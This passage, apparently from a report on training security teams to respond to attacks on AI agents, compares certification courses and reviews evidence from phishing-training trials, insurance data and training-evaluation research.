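| SANS SEC546 | Experienced defenders, including responders | 30 hours | Ask for a quote | All | 3 of 19 labs | None listed; ends with a live exercise |
| SANS SEC411 | Security staff new to AI | 24 hours | $2,999 | 1 of 5 labs | No labs, some lectures | None listed |
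| Practical DevSecOps CAASE | Security engineers and penetration testers | 40 hours | $899 | All | 2 of 50 exercises | Practical: 5 challenges in 6 hours, then a report |
| DEF CON masterclass | Application security engineers | 2 days | $3,000 | Nearly all | Part of 1 of 6 labs | None; certificate for attendance |
| Learning Tree Agentic Security | Security staff with 2 years' experience | 3 days | Ask for a quote | 4 of 6 modules | None of 6 modules | None listed |
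| Cloud Security Alliance TAISE | People responsible for AI risk | 3 days | $795 with exam | None of 10 module titles | None of 10 module titles | 60 multiple-choice questions in 2 hours |
| CompTIA SecAI+ | Security staff with about 2 years' experience | 30–60 hours | $359, exam only | A few bullet points | 1 of 15 objectives | Up to 60 questions in 1 hour, some of them practical |
| ISACA AAISM | Security managers | 2 days | $459 for members, $599 for others, plus $50 | None of 3 domain titles | None of 3 domain titles | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours |
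| GIAC GAIPS | Engineers and auditors | Varies; the matching course is SEC545 | Ask for a quote | 1 of 6 areas | None of 6 areas | Multiple-choice and practical; 2 hours in the trial version |
| OffSec AI-300 | Penetration testers | 50–100 hours | From $1,749 | Part | None | Practical, 24 hours |
| Caltech team course | Company security teams | 12–16 hours | Ask for a quote | Part | 1 of 12 sessions, plus an optional tabletop | None listed |

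SEC546 is the closest match for incident responders. One of its labs covers shutting down an agent safely, another covers detecting poisoned context, and the final one is a live defence against a multi-stage attack. Most of the other labs build preventive controls. The outline has no lab on notifying customers or tracing everything that planted text affected, so a company would have to teach those itself. Students need to be comfortable with Python, the command line and containers, which rules out many first-line analysts.

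Caltech's course may suit a mixed team better, because the university offers to adapt the labs and examples to the client's systems. Another option is COASP, a certificate from the training company EC-Council. Securium Academy's *COASP vs OSAI+ (AI-300)* describes a COASP section on AI incident response that includes evidence preservation and recovery planning. Securium has a commercial interest in the comparison, so a buyer should check EC-Council's own outline.

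Course titles can mislead teams that want to learn how to protect AI agents. GIAC's GOAA certificate is mainly about using AI to attack, and its GASAE certificate is mainly about using AI to automate security work. Learning Tree lists "memory forensics", but the lab examines a computer's working memory for malware, not an agent's stored notes.

Geller reports that more colleges are starting AI security programmes, though these remain less common than ordinary cybersecurity courses. University courses don't always cover agents in depth. For example, the University of Wisconsin–River Falls charges $2,195 for *SC-500 Cloud and AI Security Engineer Associate (Voucher Included)*, which prepares students for a certificate in Microsoft's cloud and AI products. A full graduate course such as Noctua takes at least 160 hours, so it suits someone changing careers better than a working analyst.

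### Multiple-choice exams

A multiple-choice exam can cover many topics in an hour, and every candidate is marked the same way. Good questions can also expose false beliefs. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes tests of security concepts and mentions related work on misconceptions such as "encryption is a foolproof security solution". An exam for responders could include a question on how to shut out someone who has stolen an agent's token, with "stop the agent" as a tempting wrong answer.

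Choosing "revoke the token" from four options is much easier than finding the right token during a real attack. SecAI+ includes some practical questions to narrow this gap. In its exam objectives, CompTIA (2025) asks candidates to analyse evidence of an attack and suggest controls, which is close to what an analyst does. The objectives don't mention containing an attack or recovering from one.

A candidate can also pass a certification exam despite gaps in their knowledge. TAISE has six questions on each of its ten modules and a pass mark of 80%, or 48 out of 60. A candidate could get every question wrong in "Introduction to AI Security and Safety" and "Cloud and AI Security" and still pass by answering everything else correctly.

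### Practical exams

The practical exam for CAASE gives candidates five challenges in six hours, with a pass mark of 80 out of 100, and another 24 hours to submit a written report. Someone who passes can probably exploit weaknesses in an agent without step-by-step help and explain the result in writing. Both skills are useful to an engineer who tests agents or reproduces attacks for lessons.

The exam shows much less about incident response. Candidates know that every system has a weakness, so they never have to pick out an attack from ordinary alerts or close a false alarm. They have an average of 72 minutes per challenge, while the online shop needed to block refunds within 15 minutes. Nobody calls to ask them to keep the service running, and no commander has to approve a shutdown. Candidates also aren't working on their own systems, so a pass doesn't show that they can find the right switch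 at work.

Five challenges are also a small sample. If each were worth 20 points with no partial marks, a candidate who could solve 60% of such challenges would pass about one time in three, and one who could solve 90% would fail about one time in 12. Someone who knew the answers to 60% of TAISE-style questions would pass only about one attempt in a thousand. CAASE gives partial marks, so its real odds differ, but luck still matters more with five tasks than with 60. The multiple-choice exam is more consistent, though it tests something further from the job.

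OffSec's exam lasts 24 hours and requires candidates to break into a realistic company network that uses AI. It gives more evidence of attacking skill than a six-hour test, but it doesn't test incident response. In a practical exam for responders, candidates would get a running agent, a stream of alerts and a playbook, and examiners would mark how quickly they contained the attack and what evidence survived. The technical drills described earlier already test responders this way on a company's own systems.

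### Do certificates predict performance?

Research on whether certificates help is thin, and much of it measures opinions. ISC2 (2026), which sells certificates, surveyed 1,533 people in six countries who all held at least one. It found that a "significant proportion" reported better job performance. People who have spent months studying for a certificate may be inclined to think it helped, and the survey didn't include anyone without one.

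GIAC reports that 92% of its certified candidates gained confidence and 27% were promoted. However, the EduSOC results showed that confidence is a poor substitute for skill.

An Immersive Labs survey of more than 570 senior security leaders, reported on NIST's website, was less favourable to certificates. Almost all of the organisations encouraged staff to get them, but only 32% said they were effective at mitigating cyber threats. Senior leaders may have a broader view than certificate holders, but Immersive Labs sells training that competes with certificates, and its survey also relied on opinions.

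Employers value certificates. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) identified 13 important ones from 12,161 job advertisements and posts on a programmers' forum. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) calls certificates "reliable competence indicators" because employers prefer people who hold them and pay them more. That reasoning is weak, since employers may ask for a certificate because other employers do, or to reduce the number of applications they have to review. Pay would then rise whether or not the exam measured anything useful.

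*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) measured performance directly and found that experienced professionals had no clear advantage over students specialising in security when both assessed software vulnerabilities. If years of experience don't reliably predict performance on a security task, a certificate may not either, although the study wasn't about certificates and responding to an incident is a different task.

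NIST has published what it calls an exploratory discussion paper on testing whether people can perform the tasks in its NICE framework. There is still no study that gives certified and uncertified responders the same incident and compares the results.

Even if certified people clearly respond better to attacks, the reason may be that capable people tend to seek certificates. A manager could then still use certificates to choose whom to hire, but paying to certify existing staff is justified only if the course itself improves their work.

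### When a certificate is useful

Certificates make the most sense as a common baseline. When a team includes former network engineers, developers and help-desk staff, a shared syllabus gives them the same vocabulary and fills unnoticed gaps in their knowledge. Certificates can also help a manager shortlist candidates from 200 applications for one job, as long as those candidates then annotate a real agent trace.

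CompTIA and Practical DevSecOps publish free, detailed outlines that a small team could use as a checklist when planning its own lessons. Staff who already hold an ISC2 certificate may not need another, because ISC2 has added AI security to all its existing exams, according to SiliconANGLE's *ISC2 brings AI security into the heart of cybersecurity certifications* (2026).

Outdated content is a bigger problem in courses on agents than in courses on most subjects. CompTIA launched SecAI+ in February 2026 and expects to keep the current version for about three years, though it says it may update questions in the meantime. Attacks on Copilot have changed several times over a similar period. Students get updates to SANS SEC411 only during their four months of access. ISACA requires AAISM holders to keep studying, including ten hours a year on AI according to Trainocate, but this requirement doesn't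 test whether they can still do the work.

By contrast, hardly anyone has used the new courses. OffSec opened its first OSAI+ exam dates in July 2026, and Practical DevSecOps still listed CAASE as "coming soon" in late August. The testimonials on the CAASE page come from people who took the company's other courses.

Courses and certifications may emphasize attack partly because attack exercises are easier to mark. An examiner can check immediately whether a candidate has stolen a secret file, but a containment decision is harder to judge because it depends on which systems the business can do without. The emphasis on attack suits engineers who test agents more than it suits SOC analysts.

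Providers also judge their own products. GIAC's announcement of its AI certificates quotes a SANS director calling them "a clear signal of readiness", but it includes no data on how holders perform in incidents, so buyers have no way to check whether the claim is true.

### Buying or building for a team of 12

A hypothetical company has 12 security staff, whose time costs $75 an hour including overheads. It could send everyone on a course, build six 90-minute lessons around its own agents, or train two engineers who then build the lessons. Course fees in the table are advertised prices; Practical DevSecOps sells CAASE for $899 with one exam attempt. The other figures are assumptions.

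| Option | Fees and equipment | Staff hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC411 for all 12 | $35,988 | 288 | $57,588 |
| CAASE for all 12 | $10,788 | 552 | $52,188 |
| Build the lessons in-house | $1,000 | 286 | $22,450 |
| CAASE for two engineers, who then build the lessons | $2,798 | 378 | $31,148 |

The CAASE hours include the six-hour exam but not the report. Building a course takes 160 hours to write the lessons and set up a test agent, 18 hours to teach two groups, and 108 hours of the team's time in class. The $1,000 pays for cloud computing and use of a model.

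CAASE's fees are less than a third of SEC411's, but the total costs are close because CAASE takes more staff time, which accounts for most of its cost.

Building looks cheapest mainly because it gives each person only nine hours of teaching. Per hour of learning, it costs about $208, compared with $200 for SEC411 and $109 for CAASE. The reason to build is that staff spend those nine hours on the company's own agents, tools and playbook, which no general course can cover. Building also requires an engineer who can reproduce an attack, and the lessons have to be kept up to date. At 60 hours a year, upkeep would add $4,500.

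If the lessons took twice as long to write, building them would cost $34,450, still well below the price of either course for the whole team. Team size matters more than writing time. For a team of three, building the lessons would cost about $15,700, while SEC411 would cost about $14,400 and no one would have to write anything.

For 12 people, the mixed option is a sensible default. The two engineers learn how the attacks work, and everyone else practises the response on systems they will have to use. If the exercises showed that containment was the main weakness, the company should get a quote for two places on SEC546 before choosing CAASE. The remaining budget would be better spent on drills than on ten more certificates.

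### Questions for a provider

A provider should be able to answer most of these questions in one phone call:

1. In which labs do students contain a compromised agent, and how long do those labs last? "We cover incident response" may mean one lecture.
2. Do any exercises contain no attack? Without them, students don't practise closing false alarms.
3. Could someone fail every response task and still pass the exam? Ask for the marking scheme as well as the pass mark.
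4. When did you last change the labs, and which models and products do they use? A date and version number are more useful than "continuously updated".
5. How many people have taken this particular course, and what share passed the first time? Numbers for the provider's other courses don't count.
6. Have you tested students on an unfamiliar case some weeks after the course? If so, ask for the results, including those of people who did badly.
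7. Can our staff work with our own playbook and traces? If they can, ask who will see the data and when the provider will delete it.
8. What do retakes, extra lab time and renewal cost? CAASE includes one exam attempt and 60 days of lab access, which may be tight for people on shifts.
9. Can two of our staff try a response lab before we buy 12 places? One should be a junior analyst, who will find out quickly whether the course assumes too much.

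## Whether training changes incident outcomes

Researchers don't yet know whether training staff to handle attacks on AI agents makes incidents rarer or less harmful. To test this directly, they would have to train staff at randomly chosen organisations and compare those organisations' losses over several years with losses at untrained ones. They would need very many organisations, because documented attacks on agents are still few. In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, in *AI Security Priorities*, were still asking for empirical studies of AI response playbooks before organisations adopt them widely.

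The best trials of security training so far test how ordinary employees respond to phishing. Their task differs from a security analyst's, but the trials are large and measure what people did at work, whereas many earlier studies relied on volunteers and quizzes.

### Four trials of phishing training

In a phishing simulation, an employer sends its own staff fake malicious emails and records who clicks. Many employers then show a short lesson to anyone who does. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) tested this approach in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) had tested it earlier at a large company in logistics, finance and transport.

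Two other trials used different teaching methods. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied compulsory lessons that staff at a US financial technology firm took before any test email arrived. *General Skills Training for Public Employees* (Keefer, Roseth and Santamaria, 2024) compared an online course with repeated practice emails for staff in the Argentine government. All four trials had a randomly chosen group that received no training.

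| Trial | People and length | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 hospital employees, 8 months | A lesson page after each click | Clicks 1.7 percentage points lower with training |
| Lain and colleagues | More than 14,000 company employees, 15 months | A voluntary lesson page after an employee took the bait | 3,593 clicks with training, 3,087 without |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 employees, one test email each within 3 months of training | A compulsory lecture, with or without interactive exercises | 10.5% of trained staff clicked, 9.8% of untrained staff |
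| Keefer and colleagues | 1,918 public servants, about 2 months | Invitations to an online course, or five practice emails with feedback | Course: no clear effect on clicks. Practice: clicks about 2 points lower on one of three test emails |

At UC San Diego Health, about 12.1% of trained staff clicked on a fake phishing email, compared with about 13.8% of untrained staff, averaged over ten emails. The difference was statistically significant but would barely hinder an attacker. If an attacker sent such an email to 20 people who decided independently, training would lower the chance that at least one clicked from 95% to 92%. The choice of email affected click rates far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake password notice, while 31% clicked on an email about a supposed change to the vacation policy.

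Staff ended over half of the lesson sessions within 10 seconds and more than three-quarters within a minute, and formally completed only 24%. In a typical simulation, about 90% of staff saw no lesson because the page appeared only to people who clicked. The 1.7 points are therefore a fair measure of the programme as employers usually run it, but a poor guide to how a good lesson affects someone who works through it.

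### Do interactive lessons work better?

Ho and colleagues also found an encouraging result among staff assigned to interactive lessons, in which they answered questions about an example email. Those who had completed at least one lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't. But staff chose whether to finish, and careful employees may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to avoid suspicious links, so the lessons themselves might have had no effect.

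Ho and colleagues reply that carefulness can't be the whole explanation, because people who completed a static page of advice did no better than those who abandoned it. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on finishing meaning the same thing in both groups. Staff could finish a static page by scrolling to a button, but they had to answer every question to finish the interactive version. They completed 16% to 24% of the interactive sessions and 24% to 33% of the static ones, so those who finished the interactive lessons may have been a smaller, more careful group.

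The trial at the financial technology firm avoids this problem because the employer required the lessons and assigned them at random. About 6,000 people took a lecture and a quiz, and another 6,000 took the same lecture followed by interactive exercises. When later sent a test email, 10.6% of the first group and 10.4% of the second clicked. With groups this large, the exercises are unlikely to have cut clicks by more than about 1.3 percentage points. However, the exercises took place up to three months before the test email, while the San Diego lessons appeared straight after a mistake, when people may learn more.

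Rozema and Davis have much weaker evidence about training as a whole. Compliance duties meant the firm could leave only 462 people untrained, so the comparison is uncertain by nearly three points in either direction. The trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in San Diego, so it doesn't justify a title as confident as *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*.

In the same trial, trained staff's advantage over untrained staff was over 9 points larger on the hardest emails than on the easy ones. Since capable attackers write hard emails, this would be valuable if the effect is real. But the result depends on roughly 170 untrained people who received a hard email, and another trial would have to reproduce it before anyone relied on it.

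### When training backfires, and what helped instead

In the 15-month trial, training seems to have done harm. Employees in the group with the lesson page clicked 16% more often than the others and took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 27% more often. When Lain and colleagues later asked staff about the page, 43% of those who remembered it said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Security alerts gave some participants in Li and colleagues' study of hijacked agents the same false sense of safety.

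Reading the page was voluntary, and Lain and colleagues note that they tested only this way of delivering training. In the San Diego trial, training had a small overall benefit. Together, the trials suggest that ordinary phishing training is somewhere between slightly harmful and slightly helpful.

Warnings on the emails themselves reduced clicks far more than any of the lessons did. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while those who saw a short warning above the simulated emails clicked 1,427 times. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion worked no better than a short one. The company put these warnings only on the simulated emails, so some staff may have worked out that a warning meant a test.

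Reporting also worked well. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these rates, Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, 8 to 25 of them would report it, the first probably within five minutes. A security team can therefore learn of an attack quickly even when most people miss it. Employees who heard back that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more.

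That makes reporting a better target for training than perfect vigilance, if reporting is easy. The employees in that trial had a button in their email program. The Argentine public servants had to forward suspicious emails to a specific address, and practice emails didn't get more of them to do so. In the practice-email group, 11.3% reported, compared with 11.2% of untrained staff. Keefer and colleagues write in their abstract that the practice emails improved reporting, but their main results show no overall effect. Employees who suspect that an agent has gone wrong need a reporting method closer to the button.

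### KnowBe4's figures

Companies that sell phishing training report much larger benefits. KnowBe4, one of the best-known, reports that the share of employees who fall for a simulated phishing email drops from about 34% before training to about 5% after at least a year of it. If training caused that drop, it would be among the most effective security measures a company could buy.

KnowBe4's figures compare employees before and after training, without an untrained group over the same period, so anything else that changes during the year counts as a benefit of training. The later test emails may be easier. With the San Diego emails, a company could have "improved" from 31% to 2% just by sending staff the vacation policy email first and the password notice a year later. Staff may also learn to recognise the vendor's templates, which no real attacker uses. People who keep failing may leave the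 company, and customers with poor results may cancel the service and drop out of the figures.

In the Argentine trial, staff who received practice emails clicked on an average of 10.8% of the test emails at the start and 3.2% at the end, a fall of about 70%. But over the same two months, clicks among untrained staff fell from 10.5% to 4.5%. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent improvement therefore happened without any training, probably because two of the three final emails were easy to spot.

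KnowBe4's training could account for anywhere from none to a sizeable part of the 29 points, and the published figures aren't enough to narrow that range.

The San Diego study is an indirect check, because the hospital used KnowBe4's material for its compulsory annual course. Ho and colleagues found no clear relationship between how recently staff had taken the course and how often they clicked. Staff who had finished it within the past month did about as well as those more than a year out of date. A course with a permanent benefit would produce the same pattern, but in the earlier studies they reviewed, gains on security quizzes disappeared within five months, and in one case within one month.

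### Do the results apply to specialists?

Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings hold for companies with very specialised IT staff. A SOC analyst differs from a hospital employee in several ways, some of which could make training more effective and others less.

The most obvious difference is the amount of practice. An analyst who takes all six lesson modules described earlier spends nine hours on them, while the typical San Diego employee spent a few seconds on training. Analysts also chose security as a career, so they have more reason to pay attention, but they probably know more before the course begins and so have less to learn from it.

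The tasks also differ, which may matter more. Phishing training teaches people to recognise deception, and attackers can respond by writing more convincing emails. Much of a responder's work, such as revoking a token, is no harder when the email is better written. Responders can also check immediately whether the old token still works, while an employee who deletes a suspicious email may never learn whether it was dangerous.

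The phishing results are most worrying for a SOC's ability to detect attacks. An analyst watching mostly harmless alerts is in much the same position as an employee with a full inbox. In Stevens and colleagues' exercises, a junior analyst overlooked a real trigger for two weeks, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, IT expertise didn't help people notice a hijacked agent. Analysts may also go more than five months without seeing an attack on an agent, and by then they could have forgotten much of what they learned.

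So training should help more with containing an attack and handling evidence than with noticing that something is wrong. This prediction is based on how the tasks differ. The phishing trials can't test it because none of them asked participants to contain an attack.

### Studies of responders

A cyber range is a simulated network on which teams practise defending against attacks. In a 2017 paper on how to measure learning in such exercises, Maennel, Ottis and Maennel wrote that many people believe these exercises are the most effective training for defenders, but that few studies measure what participants learn. A range can record how long a team takes to detect and stop an attack, but it is harder to tell whether a team that gets faster has become better at handling incidents or only better at that range.

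The studies discussed earlier, such as Stevens and colleagues' exercises and the EduSOC sessions, also do not cover real incidents. They give some reason to think that responders can learn from practice, but none shows how much that practice reduces the damage from an attack.

Medicine has gone further in measuring whether training changes outcomes, because hospitals see enough emergencies to count what happens to patients. In 2011, Cook and colleagues pooled 609 studies of simulation training for health workers. Compared with no training, simulation improved scores on knowledge tests by 1.2 standard deviations and skills in the simulator by about 1.1. The improvement was about 0.8 when researchers watched trainees treat real patients, and 0.5 in the patients' outcomes.

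The benefit carries over from classroom to hospital, but it shrinks by more than half. A security team should expect something similar. If drills halve the time it takes to contain a test agent, the saving in a real incident will probably be smaller, because the drill leaves out much of what slows people down.

The most encouraging medical example involves a narrow technical task, inserting a catheter into a large vein. Barsuk and colleagues (2009) had junior doctors practise it on a simulator until they reached a set standard. In the intensive care unit where they then worked, catheter infections fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of use, while a comparison unit in the same hospital had a rate of 5.0. The doctors weren't assigned at random, but the drop is large and it is clear how practice could have caused it. Revoking an agent's credentials is the same type of task, with fixed steps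 and a result a colleague can check.

Training whole teams has a more mixed record. Draycott and colleagues reported in 2006 that the rate of babies born in poor condition fell from 86.6 to 44.6 per 10,000 after a hospital in Bristol introduced compulsory drills for emergencies during birth. This was a before-and-after comparison, like KnowBe4's, but it measured real harm. In 2020, Lenguerrand and colleagues published a randomised trial of a later version of the training in 12 Scottish maternity units. They found no overall effect on the babies' condition.

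The difference has at least two possible explanations. The babies in Bristol may have done better for reasons other than the drills, such as a change in staff or equipment. Or the drills may have worked because the people who ran them had designed them for their own hospital, and lost their effect when other units adopted them. Lenguerrand and colleagues report that the Scottish units found it harder than expected to put the training into practice. If the second explanation is right, a company that buys another organisation's exercises can't count on getting the same results.

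### Insurance claims

*Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), a press release from the insurance broker Marsh, reports that organisations that regularly run tabletop exercises and breach drills are 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. The figure comes from comparing thousands of organisations' questionnaire answers with their insurance claims.

Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) lists response planning first in its introduction, but Marsh ranks it fifth, one place below awareness training and phishing tests. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that up-to-date content and realistic simulations were more strongly associated with better outcomes than the number of training sessions was.

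The link between exercises and fewer incidents is surprising, since a response begins only after something has gone wrong. A practised team may stop some intrusions before they become serious enough to count as incidents. Marsh also suggests that planning has "secondary benefits", such as prompting a company to strengthen its other controls. In both cases, the exercises would account for some of the reduction.

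Exercises would deserve no credit for the gap Marsh found if it arose only because well-run companies do more of everything, including exercises. Suppose that half of all companies are well run, with a 4% chance of a serious incident each year, and the other half are badly run, with an 8% chance. If 60% of the well-run companies and 40% of the badly run ones hold exercises, the average risk is 5.6% among companies that hold them and 6.4% among those that don't. The risk is 12.5% lower in the first group, almost exactly the difference Marsh found, even though the exercises in this example have no effect.

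Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, an earlier analysis from Marsh's parent company, explains how such figures can arise. For each security measure, analysts divided the claim rate of companies that lacked it by the claim rate of companies that had it. A ratio above one means companies with the measure had a lower claim rate. They considered each measure in isolation, although they acknowledge that companies that adopt one tend to adopt others.

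| Measure | Claim rate without it, divided by claim rate with it |
|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 |
| Phishing simulations at least once a year | 1.76 |
| Multi-factor login for remote access | 1.25 |
| Multi-factor login for administrators | 0.85 |
| Multi-factor login for critical data | 0.84 |

These numbers are unlikely to measure cause and effect, since that would mean asking administrators for a second proof of identity makes a company easier to attack. It's much more likely that companies that protect administrators' accounts differ from the rest in other ways, such as being larger or more attractive to criminals. Marsh McLennan treats a figure below one as no discernible effect, but the same hidden differences could just as easily push a figure above one.

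Taken literally, the phishing figure of 1.76 means that yearly simulations cut the chance of a claim by 43%. In the San Diego trial, randomly assigned training lowered the odds of a click by only 9.5%. Such a small change in behaviour seems unlikely to prevent nearly half of all claims, especially since many don't begin with phishing, although clicks and claims are different outcomes and simulations could also help by encouraging staff to report attacks. Since 89% of the companies ran simulations, those that didn't were unusual and probably neglected other things too.

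Companies also describe their own controls in Marsh's questionnaire, and their answers can affect the price of their insurance, so some may claim to rehearse more than they do. The comparison would then group companies that rehearse with some that don't, which could hide part of a real benefit.

According to Ho and colleagues, a Korean study of 7,089 organisations by Kweon and colleagues found that those which spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. This too is close to the evidence a manager would want, because it concerns training and real incidents, but again nobody assigned the training at random. Organisations that can spare staff for long courses can probably also afford better security, which could explain why they had fewer incidents.

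### What breaches cost

The other widely quoted source is an annual study of breach costs that the Ponemon Institute carries out for IBM. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million. This year IBM emphasises the saving from technology, reporting that organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security had costs $1.93 million lower than those that used none. The 2023 edition also reported a saving from rehearsal, of $1.49 million for organisations with high levels of response planning and testing compared with those with low levels.

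Both savings come from comparing different organisations, so they have the same problem as Marsh's 13%. A company that has automated its security or often tests its plan probably also has a larger budget and more experienced staff, either of which could reduce the cost of a breach.

IBM's study also includes only organisations that suffered a breach, 602 in the 2026 edition, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026). It therefore can't show whether rehearsal prevents breaches. It might also underestimate the value of rehearsal, because it excludes companies whose teams stopped an attack before any data leaked.

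The same limit applies to a figure about AI that security vendors are likely to repeat. Claims Journal reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to AI. If 92% of organisations without a breach also lack these controls, the figure is no evidence that lacking them leads to breaches, though the controls are sensible for other reasons.

Comparing average costs is also unreliable, because a few incidents cost far more than the rest. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) puts the median yearly loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, while the costliest tenth of losses in 2024 averaged more than $28 million. In a group of 100 companies, a single loss of that size raises the average by about $280,000.

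### How experts rank response playbooks

Experts rate response playbooks more highly than the evidence on outcomes seems to support. Gekker and colleagues list incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities for AI security. Their agenda covers the whole field, from protecting AI models against theft to background checks on staff.

They produced the ranking in three steps. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of each proposed project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then rated the effort it would take. Finally, researchers searched public sources for existing efforts of a reasonable size on the same problem. The score combines all three:

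cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides the credit among the groups working on a problem. If three groups are already working on it, a fourth is credited with a quarter of the value of solving it.

Incident response scored 1.00, the fourth-highest score, but it appears third because Gekker and colleagues show one higher-scoring area, methods for auditing AI companies, only in their list of most important priorities. The average importance of incident response was 11.5, compared with 46.9 for a national strategy to deter attacks on AI. Playbooks rank well mainly because they look cheap and few others seemed to be working on them.

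The ranking is also sensitive to a single person's rating. Before averaging, the researchers converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one top rating counts as much as ten ratings of 4. An average of 11.5 is possible only if at least one person gave incident response the top rating. If one such person had chosen 4 instead, the average would have dropped to about 5 and the score to 0.44 or less, and incident response would have fallen from fourth place to eleventh or lower. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may exaggerate extreme ratings and that the groups of experts were small.

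Several of the people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations. This financial interest matters more for the agenda's second project, standards for expert attack testing, than for playbooks. RAND, the research organisation that co-wrote the agenda, had independent reviewers check it for influence from financial interests.

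The experts were also rating the value of developing shared response recommendations for the whole field. Nobody asked them whether drilling a company's staff reduces its losses, which is the question a training manager faces. Their judgement is a good reason to write and test playbooks, but weak evidence that training people on them works. Experts had endorsed phishing training too. Ho and colleagues note that the US health department recommends monthly simulated campaigns for medium and large healthcare organisations, but they measured a benefit of 1.7 points at one such organisation.

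### How much rehearsal would have to achieve

A company has to decide whether to run exercises before better trials are available, but it can work out how large the benefit would have to be. The exercise schedule suggested earlier takes 48 hours of staff time a year, which costs $3,600 at $75 an hour. The online shop's support agent can lose at most $8,000 an hour in false refunds. At that rate, the exercises pay for themselves if they shorten one incident a year by 27 minutes. If the shop has only one incident every five years, the exercises have to shorten it by two and a quarter hours.

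Whether that is realistic depends on how long each stage of the incident takes. In the shop's worked response, almost three hours passed before the alert fired, and the team then needed only eight minutes to block refunds. An earlier alert could have saved hours, far more than a faster response could. For exercises to save 27 minutes in that incident, an unrehearsed team would have to take at least 35 minutes to do what the rehearsed team did in eight. The shop can check whether its staff take that long by timing them on a test agent before it trains them.

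## Measuring a training programme

A company that times its staff on a test agent before training has a baseline. It still has to decide what to measure afterwards and how to tell whether any improvement came from the course or from luck, practice or an easier test.

### From attendance to losses

The most widely used scheme for sorting such measurements is Donald Kirkpatrick's, from the 1950s, which has four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. *The Kirkpatrick Model*, from Kirkpatrick Partners, the firm that maintains the scheme, recommends planning from the last level backwards. The online shop would start with a loss it wants to prevent, such as false refunds, then work out what staff must do to prevent it, and then decide what to teach.

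| Measurement | Kirkpatrick level | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | None | Who had a chance to learn | Whether anyone did |
| Opinions of the course | 1, reaction | Whether staff expect to use it at work | Whether they are right |
| Knowledge test | 2, learning | Whether someone knows that a stolen token still works after the agent stops | Whether they can find and revoke the token |
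| Performance in a drill | 2, learning | Whether they can do the task when they know it is a test | Whether they would notice an attack during ordinary work |
| Conduct in a real incident | 3, behaviour | Whether they did it under real pressure | Whether the training was the reason |
| Losses | 4, results | What the attack cost | How much of that cost better-trained staff would have prevented |

Attendance is the easiest measure to record, and auditors often accept something close to it. *Conduct Routine Incident Response Exercises*, part of a specification for checking security controls, requires an organisation to have held an exercise in the past 12 months, but the organisation could meet that requirement even if every responder failed the exercise.

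The main criticism of Kirkpatrick's levels is that they look like a chain of causes but are only a list of categories. According to *Performance Evaluation*, the researcher Elwood Holton made this objection in 1996, and others have argued that motivation and working conditions affect performance as much as training does. For example, a responder who has learned to revoke a token still can't do it without access to the right system. Kirkpatrick Partners added the "performance environment" to the model in 2026, which partly answers the second criticism.

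*A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) combined 34 studies to measure the correlations between levels of training evaluation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. How much people liked a course had a correlation of 0.02 with what they had learned by the end. Knowledge at the end of a course had a correlation of 0.11 with later job performance, and a practical demonstration of skill had a correlation of 0.18. Trainees' opinion of how useful the course would be also had a correlation of 0.18 with job performance, though only three studies measured this. Feedback forms should therefore ask trainees whether they will use the training at work rather than whether they enjoyed it.

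These low correlations are a good reason not to use one level as a substitute for the next. They don't mean that training fails, because they are based on differences between trainees, and a course that improved everyone equally could still produce a correlation near zero. Alliger and colleagues also found that measures agreed better when both closely matched the content of the course (0.16, compared with 0.04 when only one did), so a drill is more informative if it uses the company's own tools and playbook.

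Only three of the 34 studies included anything that might count as results. Kirkpatrick Partners call the difficulty of measuring results "a common misconception", because organisations already track most of the figures they need. That may be true of a sales course, but a company that tracks every attack on its agents may still have too few to compare.

### Why real incidents can't be the measure

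Suppose a course lowers an organisation's yearly risk of a serious incident from 4% to 3%. To detect this, researchers would compare a trained group of organisations with an untrained one. The number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

- n is the number in each group.
- p1 is the rate without training, and p2 is the rate with it. Here they are 0.04 and 0.03.
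- p1(1 − p1) and p2(1 − p2) measure how much each group's yes-or-no results vary by chance.
- 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%.
- 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.
- (p1 − p2)² is the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many organisations.

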